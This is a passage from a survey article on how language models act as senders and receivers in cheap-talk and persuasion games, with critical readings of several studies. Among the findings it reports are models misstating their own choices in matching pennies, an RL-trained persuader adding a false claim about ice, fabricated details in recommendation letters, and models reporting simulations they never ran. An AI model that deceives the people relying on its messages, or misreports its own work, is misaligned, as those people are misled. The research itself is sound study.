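| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 | 0.0144 |

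The information scores leave out Llama, which broke the output format in 16.4 percent of its calls, above the 10 percent limit the researchers had set in advance.

The models revealed 1.8 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows at the smallest positive bias, and 4.5 times as much at the largest. As theory predicts, they revealed less as the bias grew, but they stayed close to full revelation throughout.

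The models' messages were mostly bare numbers. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. With a positive bias, the typical report was the state plus the bias, ω + b, and at b = 0.01 about 99.5 percent of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The 99.5 percent figure covers all three wordings, so at b = 0.01 the models nearly always added the bias even when the prompt reminded them to be honest.

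If a sender always says ω + b, anyone who knows b can subtract it to find the state, so the score should be close to 1 at every bias. The decline to 0.82 means some messages departed from this rule when the bias was larger. The upper limit could be part of the reason. For states above 0.88, adding 0.12 gives a number greater than 1, and a sender who stops at 1 no longer reveals the exact state.

Whether these messages are "truthful" is debatable. If a message of 0.62 is a claim about the state, it is false when the state is 0.50. But the prompts did not require the message to describe the state, so "0.62" could just as well be a request for the action the sender wants. The measurements show that the messages were informative, but not whether they were honest.

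### Hints, a trick hint and a misreading

To test whether the models could play the equilibrium, the researchers told them that it consists of intervals and how many there are. In a control version, the number they gave was two too high. No such equilibrium exists, since at b = 0.12 four intervals would require the first to have a length of −0.47. The control should therefore distinguish models that do the calculation from those that simply follow the hint.

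| Model | Messages stating a correct equilibrium interval, right hint | Same, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four non-reasoning models | 0% | 0% |

With the right hint, all four reasoning models could produce correct intervals at least some of the time, and none of the other models could. When given the wrong hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored it and stated the true intervals, most often at the larger biases, where there are few intervals. GPT-5.5 tended to reply with labels that fit the false number of intervals, such as "Interval 9". Its success with the right hint could therefore come from working out the equilibrium, or from using a standard formula to divide the range into whatever number of intervals it is given. The researchers add that the formula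 is probably in the training data, so even a correct answer may be recall. The wrong-hint data are incomplete for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, which each have fewer than 90 of the planned 200 messages at one bias level.

The right hint made the senders worse off by the study's measure, raising the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. It also reduced the information in 30 of them.

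A separate comprehension test asked for the receiver's ideal action and the sender's. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 attempts and the others in 39 of 60, with Llama responsible for most of the failures. The researchers conclude that the models understood the game and still did not play the equilibrium. But the test is easy. The correct answers are ω and ω + b, and the models usually sent ω + b as their message. A model could pass the test and send the same messages by stating the action it wants, without considering how the receiver would interpret the number.

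The first analysis of the hint experiment was wrong because the program took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line to all of them. That works when every message is a bare number, but after the hint one message might read "Interval 7" and another "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the program put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the correct intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54, almost the same as the equilibrium's 0.53.

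The method for counting intervals had another error. It penalised each additional interval so heavily that it could never count more than two, even when the sender played the equilibrium perfectly. An alternative decoder, which used a general numerical summary of each message's meaning, could not recover the values of the numbers and classed nearly full revelation as close to babbling.

The researchers then added a check that involves no fitting. A program extracts the interval from the text and tests whether it contains the true state and matches an equilibrium interval to within 0.005. The percentages in the table come from this check and are the most trustworthy figures in the study.

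### Was revealing everything the profitable choice?

The researchers argue that the models were right not to play the equilibrium, which they call a "payoff trap" against the receiver in their study. The loss figures support this, since the models lost about 0.016 at b = 0.12 and would have lost 0.050 by playing the equilibrium. Whether full revelation is the profitable choice depends on the receiver.

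The program fits a new receiver to each sender's messages. If a sender adds 0.12 to every number, the fitted receiver subtracts 0.12. Exaggeration therefore cannot raise the average action, and the sender's loss is always b² plus the receiver's remaining error. The sender can do better only by making the receiver more accurate, so full revelation is always best. The same is true of a sender who commits to a scheme that the receiver knows. But the neutral prompt described a one-shot game, in which the receiver interprets messages the same way even if the sender changes the message.

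The table shows outcomes for different receivers when b = 0.12. It omits small corrections near 1, where the action reaches its upper limit.

| Sender's report | Loss if the receiver takes it literally | Loss if the receiver subtracts b | Loss with a refitted receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 |
| ω + b | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| ω + 2b | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 |

The sender's exact best response to a literal receiver is ω + b, which gets it the action it wants every time. If the receiver subtracts b, the best response is ω + 2b, and reporting ω + b has a regret of 0.0144. All three reports do equally well against the refitted receiver, so a test with that receiver cannot distinguish a sender who exaggerates skilfully from an honest one.

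The prompts give the models little information about what kind of receiver to expect. They omit that the receiver knows b, which the standard game requires, and that all states are equally likely. A sender with only this information could reasonably expect the receiver to take a number at face value, in which case ω + b is the right message. That expectation would be harder to defend if the prompts had included the fact that the receiver knows b.

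By the standards used for the hiring game, the models chose a rule that would be optimal if they could commit to it and is also a best response to a credulous receiver. The rule is not an equilibrium strategy, because once a receiver learns to subtract b, the sender has a reason to add more. It is unknown whether the models best-responded to their own beliefs, because the researchers did not ask them what kind of receiver they expected. Other experiments do check actions against stated beliefs.

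### People exaggerate too

Human senders also reveal more than they would in equilibrium. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in 2006), Cai and Wang had students at the University of California, Los Angeles play a simplified version of the game for money. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9, and the sender wanted that number to be d higher than the state.

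| Bias d | Most informative equilibrium | Predicted correlation between state and message | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full revelation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 1 or 3; 5, 7 or 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1; 3, 5, 7 or 9 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Babbling | 0 | 0.39 |

The states cover a range of about ten, so d = 1.2 is roughly equivalent to b = 0.12, the largest bias in the LLM study. At that level the students' messages were also very informative. They were much less informative at d = 4, but *Truthful AI Advisors* has no comparable condition. Its largest bias is less than half of the 0.25 at which babbling becomes the only equilibrium. We therefore can't tell from these two studies whether LLMs reveal more than people do when interests are far apart.

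At a bias of d = 4, senders earned 37 points on average, compared with 29 in equilibrium, while receivers earned 66, compared with 72. This pattern would be expected if some receivers trusted inflated messages too much. One group played 31 rounds at this bias, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign that the players learned to play more as the theory predicts.

One explanation for this behaviour is level-k thinking, which assumes that players best-respond to an opponent who thinks one step less than they do. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes every message. A level-1 sender expects to be believed and adds the bias. A level-1 receiver expects that sender and subtracts the bias. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to subtract it and exaggerates further. At d = 4, this sender says 9, the top of the scale, in every state, and a level-2 receiver ignores the message.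 Low-level senders' messages still reveal a lot about the state, which produces over-revelation even if the senders place no value on honesty.

In the 31-round session, Cai and Wang could classify 24 of the 32 senders by type, assigning a sender to a type if at least about 60 percent of the sender's messages fitted it. Two senders mostly told the truth, eight mostly added the bias, ten mostly said 9 whatever the state, and four mostly followed the best strategy against the actual receivers. That strategy would have earned 50.3 points on average, compared with 46.1 for adding the bias and 22.8 for telling the truth. Adding the bias was therefore a fairly good response to real people, with a regret of about four points, although it would not have misled any receiver in an equilibrium.

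The classification has weaknesses. The more sophisticated types behave very similarly in this game, and a quarter of the senders fitted no type. Cai and Wang also tried a model in which players have correct beliefs but make random errors, and it explained the communication patterns reasonably well.

Later experiments looked more directly at how senders think. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked senders' eyes and found that they looked at the payoffs in a pattern consistent with level-k thinking. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found over-revelation, with players in Taiwan, and sorted them into similar types.

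The main rival explanation is that people dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, put players in teams of two and had teammates exchange opinions about how to play, which revealed what they expected from the other side. In the game about private information, the vast majority of truthful choices were best responses to those expectations, even though the expectations did not match the equilibrium. The players also did a separate reporting task without an opponent, and their honesty in that task poorly predicted their honesty in the game. Both results favour strategic thinking over a preference for truth.

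The LLMs' messages match the level-1 sender exactly. A dislike of lying, or training with a similar effect, would not explain well why the messages exceed ω by exactly b. But the models may not have reasoned about a believing receiver, since a model that simply states its preferred action would send the same number. Telling the sender that the receiver knows b and will subtract it could separate the two explanations. A model that reasons about the receiver should then send ω + 2b, while one that states its preferred action would still send ω + b.

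### Saying one thing and doing another

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tests whether models misstate their own choices when nobody has asked them to deceive. The model picks A or B and sends a message to the other player, who then picks. Taylor and Bergen count a mismatch when the message names the option the model did not choose. The paper was first posted in April 2025, and a later version covers 18 models, including Claude 3, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and several open-weight reasoning models.

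Here the sender's private information is its own action, so the model itself determines what there is to hide. In the Crawford–Sobel game, chance picks the state, and in a price negotiation the private information would typically be a reservation price. The model's action also affects the payoffs directly, which a pure sender's messages never do.

The main condition is matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Taylor and Bergen ran each condition 144 times per model and compared it with versions in which deception should be less useful:

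- Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in matching pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero.
- Eleven did so more often when the message came before the other player's choice than when it came afterwards and could no longer affect anything.
- Eight did so less often after the reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong". The mismatches disappeared completely for GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate.

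The comparison with a stag hunt was less clear. In that game, both players do best by choosing A together, while B is safe because it gives the same payoff whatever the partner does. Only four models misstated their choice significantly more often in matching pennies than in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, models announced A and chose B 244 times, and announced B and chose A 66 times. Announcing A before choosing B gained the model nothing and could only hurt a partner who believed the announcement.

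The models' sensitivity to the payoffs and the order of moves suggests that they were responding to incentives, but this is weaker evidence of good play than it may seem. No second player received the messages, and Taylor and Bergen assume a receiver who believes the message when they call a mismatch deceptive. A receiver who expected constant lying would reverse every message. In matching pennies, the sender's message is useless to the receiver only if it is false half the time, and the highest rate of false messages among the models was about 50 percent. Taylor and Bergen mention this but consider it far too little evidence that the models reasoned that way.

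As in *Truthful AI Advisors*, the prompt's description of the receiver affects the model's behavior. The original prompts did not explicitly state what the other player knew. When Taylor and Bergen added this information for Llama 3 70B, its mismatches in matching pennies fell significantly.

### A secret that allies share

Revealing information never hurt the sender in the Crawford–Sobel experiment, because the receiver was refitted. In the Chameleon, a party game, revealing information can make a player lose. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had LLMs from 2024 and 2025 play the game in groups of four.

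Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is secret, but not which player is the chameleon. The chameleon does not know the secret word. Each player in turn says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is wrong, the chameleon wins. If it is right, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The other three therefore have to show each other that they know the word without making it obvious to the chameleon.

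The players who know the secret word could win 23 percent of the time without using it. If they all give the same uninformative answer and vote for whoever spoke first, they catch the chameleon in one game out of four. The chameleon then has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the word, so they win with probability 1/4 × 15/16 ≈ 0.23. The LLMs did much worse, as the table shows for 100 games per model against a GPT-5 chameleon.

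| Model playing the other three | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Games won by the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

When the same model played all four roles, the three players who knew the secret won between 0 and 6 percent of games, except for Qwen3 with 11 percent, compared with the benchmark of 23 percent. They lost because their words gave the secret away. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the first player's word alone was enough for the chameleon to guess correctly about 85 percent of the time. The benchmark assumes that the players can agree on a strategy beforehand, which the LLMs could not do, but that does not explain the losses, because all the models except Qwen3 caught the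 chameleon more often than the benchmark's 25 percent.

In the Chameleon, the sender's word reaches two allies and an opponent, and the sender cannot tell them apart, whereas a two-player sender–receiver game has only one receiver to consider. The players are trying to identify one another, so complete silence would put them at a disadvantage. No one needs to lie, because a word can be true and still too vague to help the chameleon. The game has no numerical state or bias, so there is no exact best word to compare with a model's choice. The 23 percent figure is a low benchmark that a better strategy should exceed.

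Still, these games provide some evidence about what models do when vagueness is the better strategy, a question *Truthful AI Advisors* leaves open. The models in these games, most of them older than the reasoning models in that study, revealed too much even when doing so made them lose.

Telling the models to be cryptic helped only a little. In games among copies of Llama 3.1, the instruction reduced the share of caught chameleons who guessed the word from 86 to 68 percent, but it also made the chameleon harder to catch, and the other three players' win rate rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Karabag and colleagues then shifted the model's internal activations in the direction associated with less revealing answers. The share of caught chameleons who guessed the word fell to 48 percent, and the other three players won 11 percent of games. The same method raised Qwen3's win rate from 11 to 18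 percent, still below what the players could have achieved by saying nothing informative.

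## Persuasion in ordinary language

So far the professor has had two possible messages, a recommendation or none. A real letter of recommendation is a page of text, and nobody can list all the letters a professor might write.

In theory this makes little difference. If the employer is rational and knows the professor's scheme, a letter affects the hiring decision only through the employer's posterior belief about the student. The professor could replace every letter that gets a student hired with the single word "hire", so a committed sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions.

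But that argument works only if the employer can calculate the posterior. The employer would have to know how likely the professor was to write these exact words about an excellent student and about a weak one, and nobody knows those probabilities. Wording can also change what a reader believes without revealing anything about the student. Without the posterior, researchers can't calculate the best letter or the regret of any other letter.

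Studies of free text therefore use substitutes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, from September 2025, measures how far a receiver's stated opinion moves. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) sort each letter into "recommend" or "do not recommend" and compare the rates with the known solution. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ask an LLM what a reader would believe after seeing a text, then calculate the best signalling scheme for that belief.

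### Measuring a change of opinion

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* takes its claims from four existing datasets, including debates from debate.org and posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The prompt instructs the sender to argue for a claim. The receiver rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7, reads the sender's argument and gives a new rating. The persuasion gain is the change in rating. In a longer version, the two models exchange questions and arguments for three rounds.

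The main experiment used 475 claims, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. All the senders date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Sender | Average gain, one round | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

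A single argument hardly moved this receiver, whoever wrote it. Three rounds moved it much further, and the stronger models did best.

The researchers then trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning. The sender writes an argument, the change in the receiver's rating is its reward, and the training algorithm makes arguments that earn high rewards more likely. Training used about 2,700 claims and only one receiver, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the gain after one round and after three for the better known of the two algorithms they tried.

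| Sender | Against Llama-3.1-8B | Against Qwen2.5-7B | Against Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 1.21 / 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 1.45 / 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.71 / 1.06 | 1.48 / 1.81 |

Training helped against all three receivers, so the sender did not just learn one model's quirks. But changing the receiver often mattered more than changing the sender. In one round, the untrained 3B model moved Mistral-7B about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A sender's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the receiver.

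In one printed example, the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, was at first neutral on the claim that ice melts when sufficiently heated. The untrained sender wrote a short paragraph about phase transitions, and the receiver stayed neutral. The trained sender wrote a much longer answer, which included the false statement that the melting point rises as the ice warms up, and the receiver began to lean towards agreement. The sender had no private information about ice. Because the reward depends only on the receiver's rating, a false sentence reduces the reward only if it makes that rating less favourable.

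The example also shows that the benchmark differs greatly from Bayesian persuasion. According to the printed prompts, the sender knows the true state, but it receives only the claim and the side to argue. A sender that argues for the claim whether or not it is true has no signaling scheme to choose.

The average gain is hard to reconcile with the theory. Posteriors must average to the prior, so if the 1–7 rating tracks belief, Bayesian receivers whose priors were right on average should show no average gain. So either the receivers began too sceptical of these claims, or they did not update as the theory requires.

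The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that the models choose information strategically. First, gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium to high confidence in the claim. This matches the theory only partly at best, since the theory predicts the largest gains for intermediate beliefs. Second, larger models repeated themselves less from round to round, which the researchers take as a proxy for how much each message reveals about the state. But varied text can still be uninformative, and no state was drawn for the messages to reveal.

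### Searching for better prompts

Li and colleagues stay much closer to the original game. In their version of the hiring game, an LLM invents a record of grades, projects and internships for each student, and a third of the students are strong. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads the record and writes a letter, and another copy reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student. The payoffs are the usual ones. They treat two other games in the same way. One is the game between the prosecutor and the judge, and in the other a police force announces which roads it is patrolling.

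A full strategy for the professor would specify a letter for every possible student. Li and colleagues instead treat the prompt as the strategy. A prompt sets a feature of the writing, such as a positive tone, and the LLM does the rest. They search for good prompts with an existing method called the prompt-space response oracle, which works as follows:

1. Each side starts with one prompt.
2. The models play every pairing of the two sides' prompts, and a program records the average payoffs in a table.
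3. A solver finds an equilibrium of this small table, which gives each side a mixture, meaning a probability for each of its prompts.
4. For each side, an LLM writes new prompts and looks for one that does better against the other side's current mixture. This is the approximate best response. The LLM writes eight candidates at a time and sees the ten best so far with their scores.
5. The new prompts join the table, and the process returns to step 2. It stops when neither side finds a prompt that it does not already have.

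On its own, this loop would not find the professor's best commitment. If the employer trusted the letters, the professor would switch to a prompt to praise everyone, and the employer would then switch to a prompt to ignore the letters, as in cheap talk.

Li and colleagues therefore build commitment into the game. They include the professor's writing styles and their probabilities in the employer's prompt, so the employer can refuse if the professor praises too freely. They also subtract a penalty from the professor's score when following the letter would be against the employer's interest.

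They report that, averaged over 20 runs, the search reproduced the known solutions of all three games. Performance fell slightly when they stopped forcing each letter towards a clear verdict. In both versions, the professor learned to describe every strong student truthfully, which is optimal. In a separate check, they made the professor's letters either fully honest or uninformative, and the employer found the right response in each game.

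It is less clear how close the two sides came to equilibrium. Exploitability, the amount players could still gain by switching to a best response, fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of search. If exploitability is on the same scale as the payoffs, 0.1 is large compared with the regret of 0.00067 in o3's printed run, where the sender only had to name a number. The true exploitability is higher if the search missed a better prompt.

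Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Taking the professor's styles out of the employer's prompt barely changed how often the professor misdescribed weak students, while removing the penalty changed it a lot. They suggest that reputation in repeated play can substitute for commitment, but the game they tested was one-shot. A simpler explanation is that the professor's behavior came mostly from the penalty. The penalty is the theory's condition that the receiver should want to follow the message, so the scoring rule already contained part of the answer.

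Free text also allows a kind of lying that the numerical game does not. When the professor commits to η = 1/2, a recommendation for a weak student deceives nobody, because the employer knows how often weak students get one. But one of the printed letters fabricates parts of a weak student's record, and an employer who knows the professor's overall style still cannot tell which sentences to believe.

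The method comes with a proof that it converges to an approximate equilibrium. The proof rewrites the persuasion problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then applies an existing theorem about such games. That theorem requires a procedure that finds a nearly best response whenever the algorithm needs one. Li and colleagues use the LLM's prompt search as this procedure, but they do not prove that it finds nearly best responses. If the LLM fails to find a good prompt, the loop stops anyway and the result looks like an equilibrium. The proof also does not cover letters that none of the available prompts would produce.

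In a longer version, the professor faced the same employer repeatedly. The professor was fairly honest at first, then learned to gain by deceiving the employer. After the employer retaliated, the professor settled on a low rate of deception. Li and colleagues suggested that persuasion might therefore work like bargaining, an idea that *Information Bargaining* developed four months later.

### Moving the prior before the signal

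Those letters combine information and wording. Dütting and colleagues separate the two in their model by defining framing as text that the sender chooses before learning the state. The text is the same in every state, so it carries no information about the state, but it can still change the receiver's prior. Their example is a clothing brand that picks one slogan for a whole product line and then decides which products to discount. The slogan is the framing, and the discount is the signal because it depends on the product. The customer starts from the prior that the slogan created and updates on the discount by Bayes' rule.

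The hiring game shows how framing changes the best scheme. Suppose the professor's department publishes a brochure that makes its students sound better or worse than they are. One third of the students are still excellent, but the employer now believes that the share is p. Following recommendations has an expected payoff, in the employer's eyes, of

p − (1 − p)η,

so the employer hires recommended students as long as η is at most p/(1 − p). The professor chooses the largest η that works. The payoffs in the table use the true share of excellent students, and ties go to the professor.

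| Employer's prior after the brochure | Best η | Professor's payoff | Employer's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.778 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.333 |

In every row the employer expects to break even. When the employer's prior is 0.4, the professor can recommend two thirds of the weak students instead of half, and the employer loses 0.111 per student. At 0.5 the professor recommends everyone, since the brochure alone is enough to get every student hired. If the brochure understates the share of strong students, the professor has to be more honest and the employer comes out ahead. An employer with a correct prior never does worse than refusing everyone, whatever scheme the professor commits to, so these losses come entirely from the framing.

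Now suppose that the professor's scheme is fixed at η = 1/2. The employer hires nobody when the prior is 0.33, but hires two thirds of the students when it is 1/3. Dütting and colleagues make the same point with a prosecutor whose payoff jumps from 0 to 0.66. (Their text swaps the guilty and innocent defendants, but the numbers are right once this is corrected.) They prove that such jumps are typical when the scheme is fixed, and that finding even a nearly optimal framing is NP-hard.

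Choosing the framing and the scheme together is easier. The sender's best payoff then changes smoothly with the receiver's prior, as in the table. If the sender can induce any belief and cares only about the receiver's action, the trivial solution is to choose a framing that makes the receiver want to take the action the sender prefers, and to reveal nothing.

The smoothness does not protect a sender who misjudges the framing and leaves no margin. If the professor expects a prior of 0.4 and the brochure produces 0.39, an η of 0.667 is too high and the employer hires nobody. An η of 0.63 would have kept the employer hiring and lowered the professor's payoff by only about 0.024. Dütting and colleagues' robustness result likewise requires either a receiver who tolerates small losses or a sender who leaves a small margin.

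A test of the joint approach uses a fictional outdoor brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious shoppers. One LLM writes a slogan and a product description, and GPT-5.2 estimates what the shoppers would believe after reading them. A program computes the best use of discounts for that belief, multiplies the brand's payoff by a score for factual accuracy, and returns the result to the first LLM for another attempt. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the starting text, which was taken from the real brand Patagonia. Claude's best slogan was "City Sharp. Mountain Ready."

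GPT-5.2's estimates for the starting text were close to the judgments of 55 people recruited online, but the reported improvement is based on its estimates for the new slogans. A search that optimises against an estimator tends to find texts that the estimator overrates, so the new slogans need to be tested with people too.

### Information or wording?

A persuader could do better by choosing well what to reveal or by writing more effectively. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the two. In its experiments, a persuader who knows whether an offer is good writes a message, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. The persuader describes its own signalling scheme in the message, for instance by telling a car buyer that it would lie about a bad car 80 percent of the time. One version adds explicit calculations of the posterior and the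 expected payoff, while another makes the same case in everyday language.

This is cheap talk, because the persuader has already seen the state and nothing binds it to the scheme it describes. A seller with a bad car can claim to lie at whatever rate will make the sale. The method nevertheless worked in experiments by He and colleagues. With GPT-5 as the persuader, LLM receivers accepted 98 percent of offers that came with calculations, compared with 61 percent when the persuader had the same information about payoffs but used conventional rhetoric.

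To find out why, the researchers replaced the calculations with incorrect ones, or with irrelevant ones in the same format. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both sender and receiver, and each figure is based on 100 scenarios.

| Calculations in the message | Accepted by receivers told about Bayesian persuasion | Accepted by other receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 47% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |

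The receivers noticed wrong arithmetic, but irrelevant arithmetic persuaded them almost as well as the correct version. With 100 scenarios, chance alone could produce gaps of five or eight points. The paper's summary says that the gains come from "genuine Bayesian reasoning", but the figures support the paper's own discussion of them, which attributes most of the gains to the authority that calculations lend to a message.

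When He and colleagues tripled the receiver's loss from accepting a bad offer, acceptance fell from 96 to 31 percent for messages with calculations, but only from 58 to 50 percent for the everyday version. The receiver is supposed to weigh gains against losses, so the smaller drop looks more like a failure to respond to the stakes than like robustness, which is how they describe it.

In theory, no scheme can make a rational employer with a correct prior hire more than two thirds of the students, so a professor who gets 90 percent hired must be relying on something besides information. Applying this limit requires a known prior and known payoffs, which the opinion benchmark lacks. The gains on that benchmark are good evidence that some models write more persuasive arguments than others, but they do not show that any model chose strategically what to reveal.

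A proper control would use the hiring game with real letters. The experimenter would first replace each letter with its bare verdict, "recommended" or "not recommended", and tell the employer how often weak students receive each one. Any fall in hiring would measure what the prose had added, though some of that could be real detail about the student, which a neutral summary of the facts would preserve. Next, the experimenter would restore the full letters but assign them to students at random, and tell the employer so. The letters would then reveal nothing about the students, so a rational employer would hire nobody, and any remaining hires would be the effect of wording alone.

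The sender should be tested too. If the employer loses 2 instead of 1 by hiring a weak student, the highest η that the employer will accept falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A professor who chooses information strategically should then recommend half as many weak students, while one who merely writes well has no reason to change. Li and colleagues' set-up could accommodate all of these tests, but the opinion benchmark would first need a sender whose message can depend on the truth.

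## Receivers: belief, doubt and refusal

An employer who gets a letter of recommendation has to estimate how likely the professor was to write it about an excellent student and about a weak one, use that to judge how likely this student is to be excellent, and then choose the decision with the highest expected payoff. When the only options are to hire or refuse, a mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong decision. Having more options makes it possible to tell the mistakes apart.

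### One letter, three mistakes

Suppose the employer can also offer an internship, which risks little, or a permanent job, which risks a lot. A one-year contract has the same payoffs as hiring in the original game.

| Offer | Payoff if excellent | Payoff if weak | Expected payoff at a posterior of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internship | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| One-year contract | 1 | −1 | 0 |
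| Permanent job | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

A third of the students are excellent, as before. This professor recommends all of them and half of the weak ones. The posterior after a recommendation is

(1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2,

so the best offer is an internship. A mistake at each step leads to a different offer:

- **What the sender would say.** An employer who takes letters at face value assumes that weak students never get one. Its posterior is 1 and it offers a permanent job, with a regret of 0.625.
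- **Updating.** An employer who knows the professor's habits but forgets that most students are weak starts from even odds and reaches a posterior of 2/3. It offers a one-year contract, with a regret of 0.125.
- **Choosing.** An employer who correctly reaches 1/2 may refuse because the student is as likely to be weak as excellent. This overlooks that an internship gains twice as much from an excellent student as it loses on a weak one. The regret is again 0.125.

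Two mistakes can also cancel out. An employer who wrongly thinks the professor recommends everyone, and forgets that most students are weak, puts the chance that the student is strong at 1/2 and offers the internship.

In Bayesian persuasion the first step drops out, because the professor announces the recommendation rates.

### Updating when the probabilities are known

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) provide the cleanest recent test of belief updating in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They built five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate how likely each result was for each class. The model chose experiments one at a time and stated its posterior after each result, and a program computed the exact posterior. A receiver who knows the signalling scheme faces the same kind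 of task.

Without reasoning, all five open-weight models in the test did badly. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program did. The program also chose its own experiments, so the gap partly reflects the models' worse choices of experiment. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, which can be enough to change a receiver's decision. In the example above, the employer should switch from an internship to a one-year contract at a posterior of 0.6. An employer who estimates 0.65 when the correct posterior is 0.55 makes the wrong offer, despite correctly thinking that the student is probably excellent.

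The three newer models (two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6) gave nearly exact posteriors with reasoning switched on, however many results they had seen. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version of the task, where no formula gives the answer, models without tools sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct posteriors once it could run code.

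A receiver that reads free text has to estimate the probabilities itself. Filbry and colleagues tested a similar situation with a game of twenty questions about animals. They compared each model's beliefs with its own judgments of how likely each answer was. Reasoning helped here too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

They also found that models contradict themselves more across separate chats than within one. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they tested. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one out of 30. An experimenter who asks for a receiver's belief in one chat and its action in another may therefore find a mismatch that would not exist within a single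 chat.

An earlier paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), also found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule. It compared models from five families before any chat training. However, Sobotka and colleagues found that the internal beliefs of open-weight models drifted away from Bayesian updating over repeated play.

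Evidence in ordinary language is harder to score. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into persuasion games. The prosecution presents evidence over three rounds, and an LLM acting as the court convicts or acquits after each round. The evidence most favourable to conviction comes first in one condition and last in the other. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

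Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should make no difference once the court has seen all of it. Cheng and colleagues report more convictions when the strongest evidence came first, even when they prompted for Bayesian updating, and they interpret this as a bias towards early evidence. Only the third round can test that interpretation, because only then have the courts in both conditions seen all the evidence. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases in one condition and 22 percent in the other, but the rates should have differed because the courts had seen different evidence. A fall in convictions after weak evidence is also consistent with Bayes' rule if that evidence favours the defendant.

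### Who gains if I believe this?

The calculations so far take the sender's habits as given. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models work them out from the sender's motives. Their benchmark assumes that a speaker values each possible outcome at

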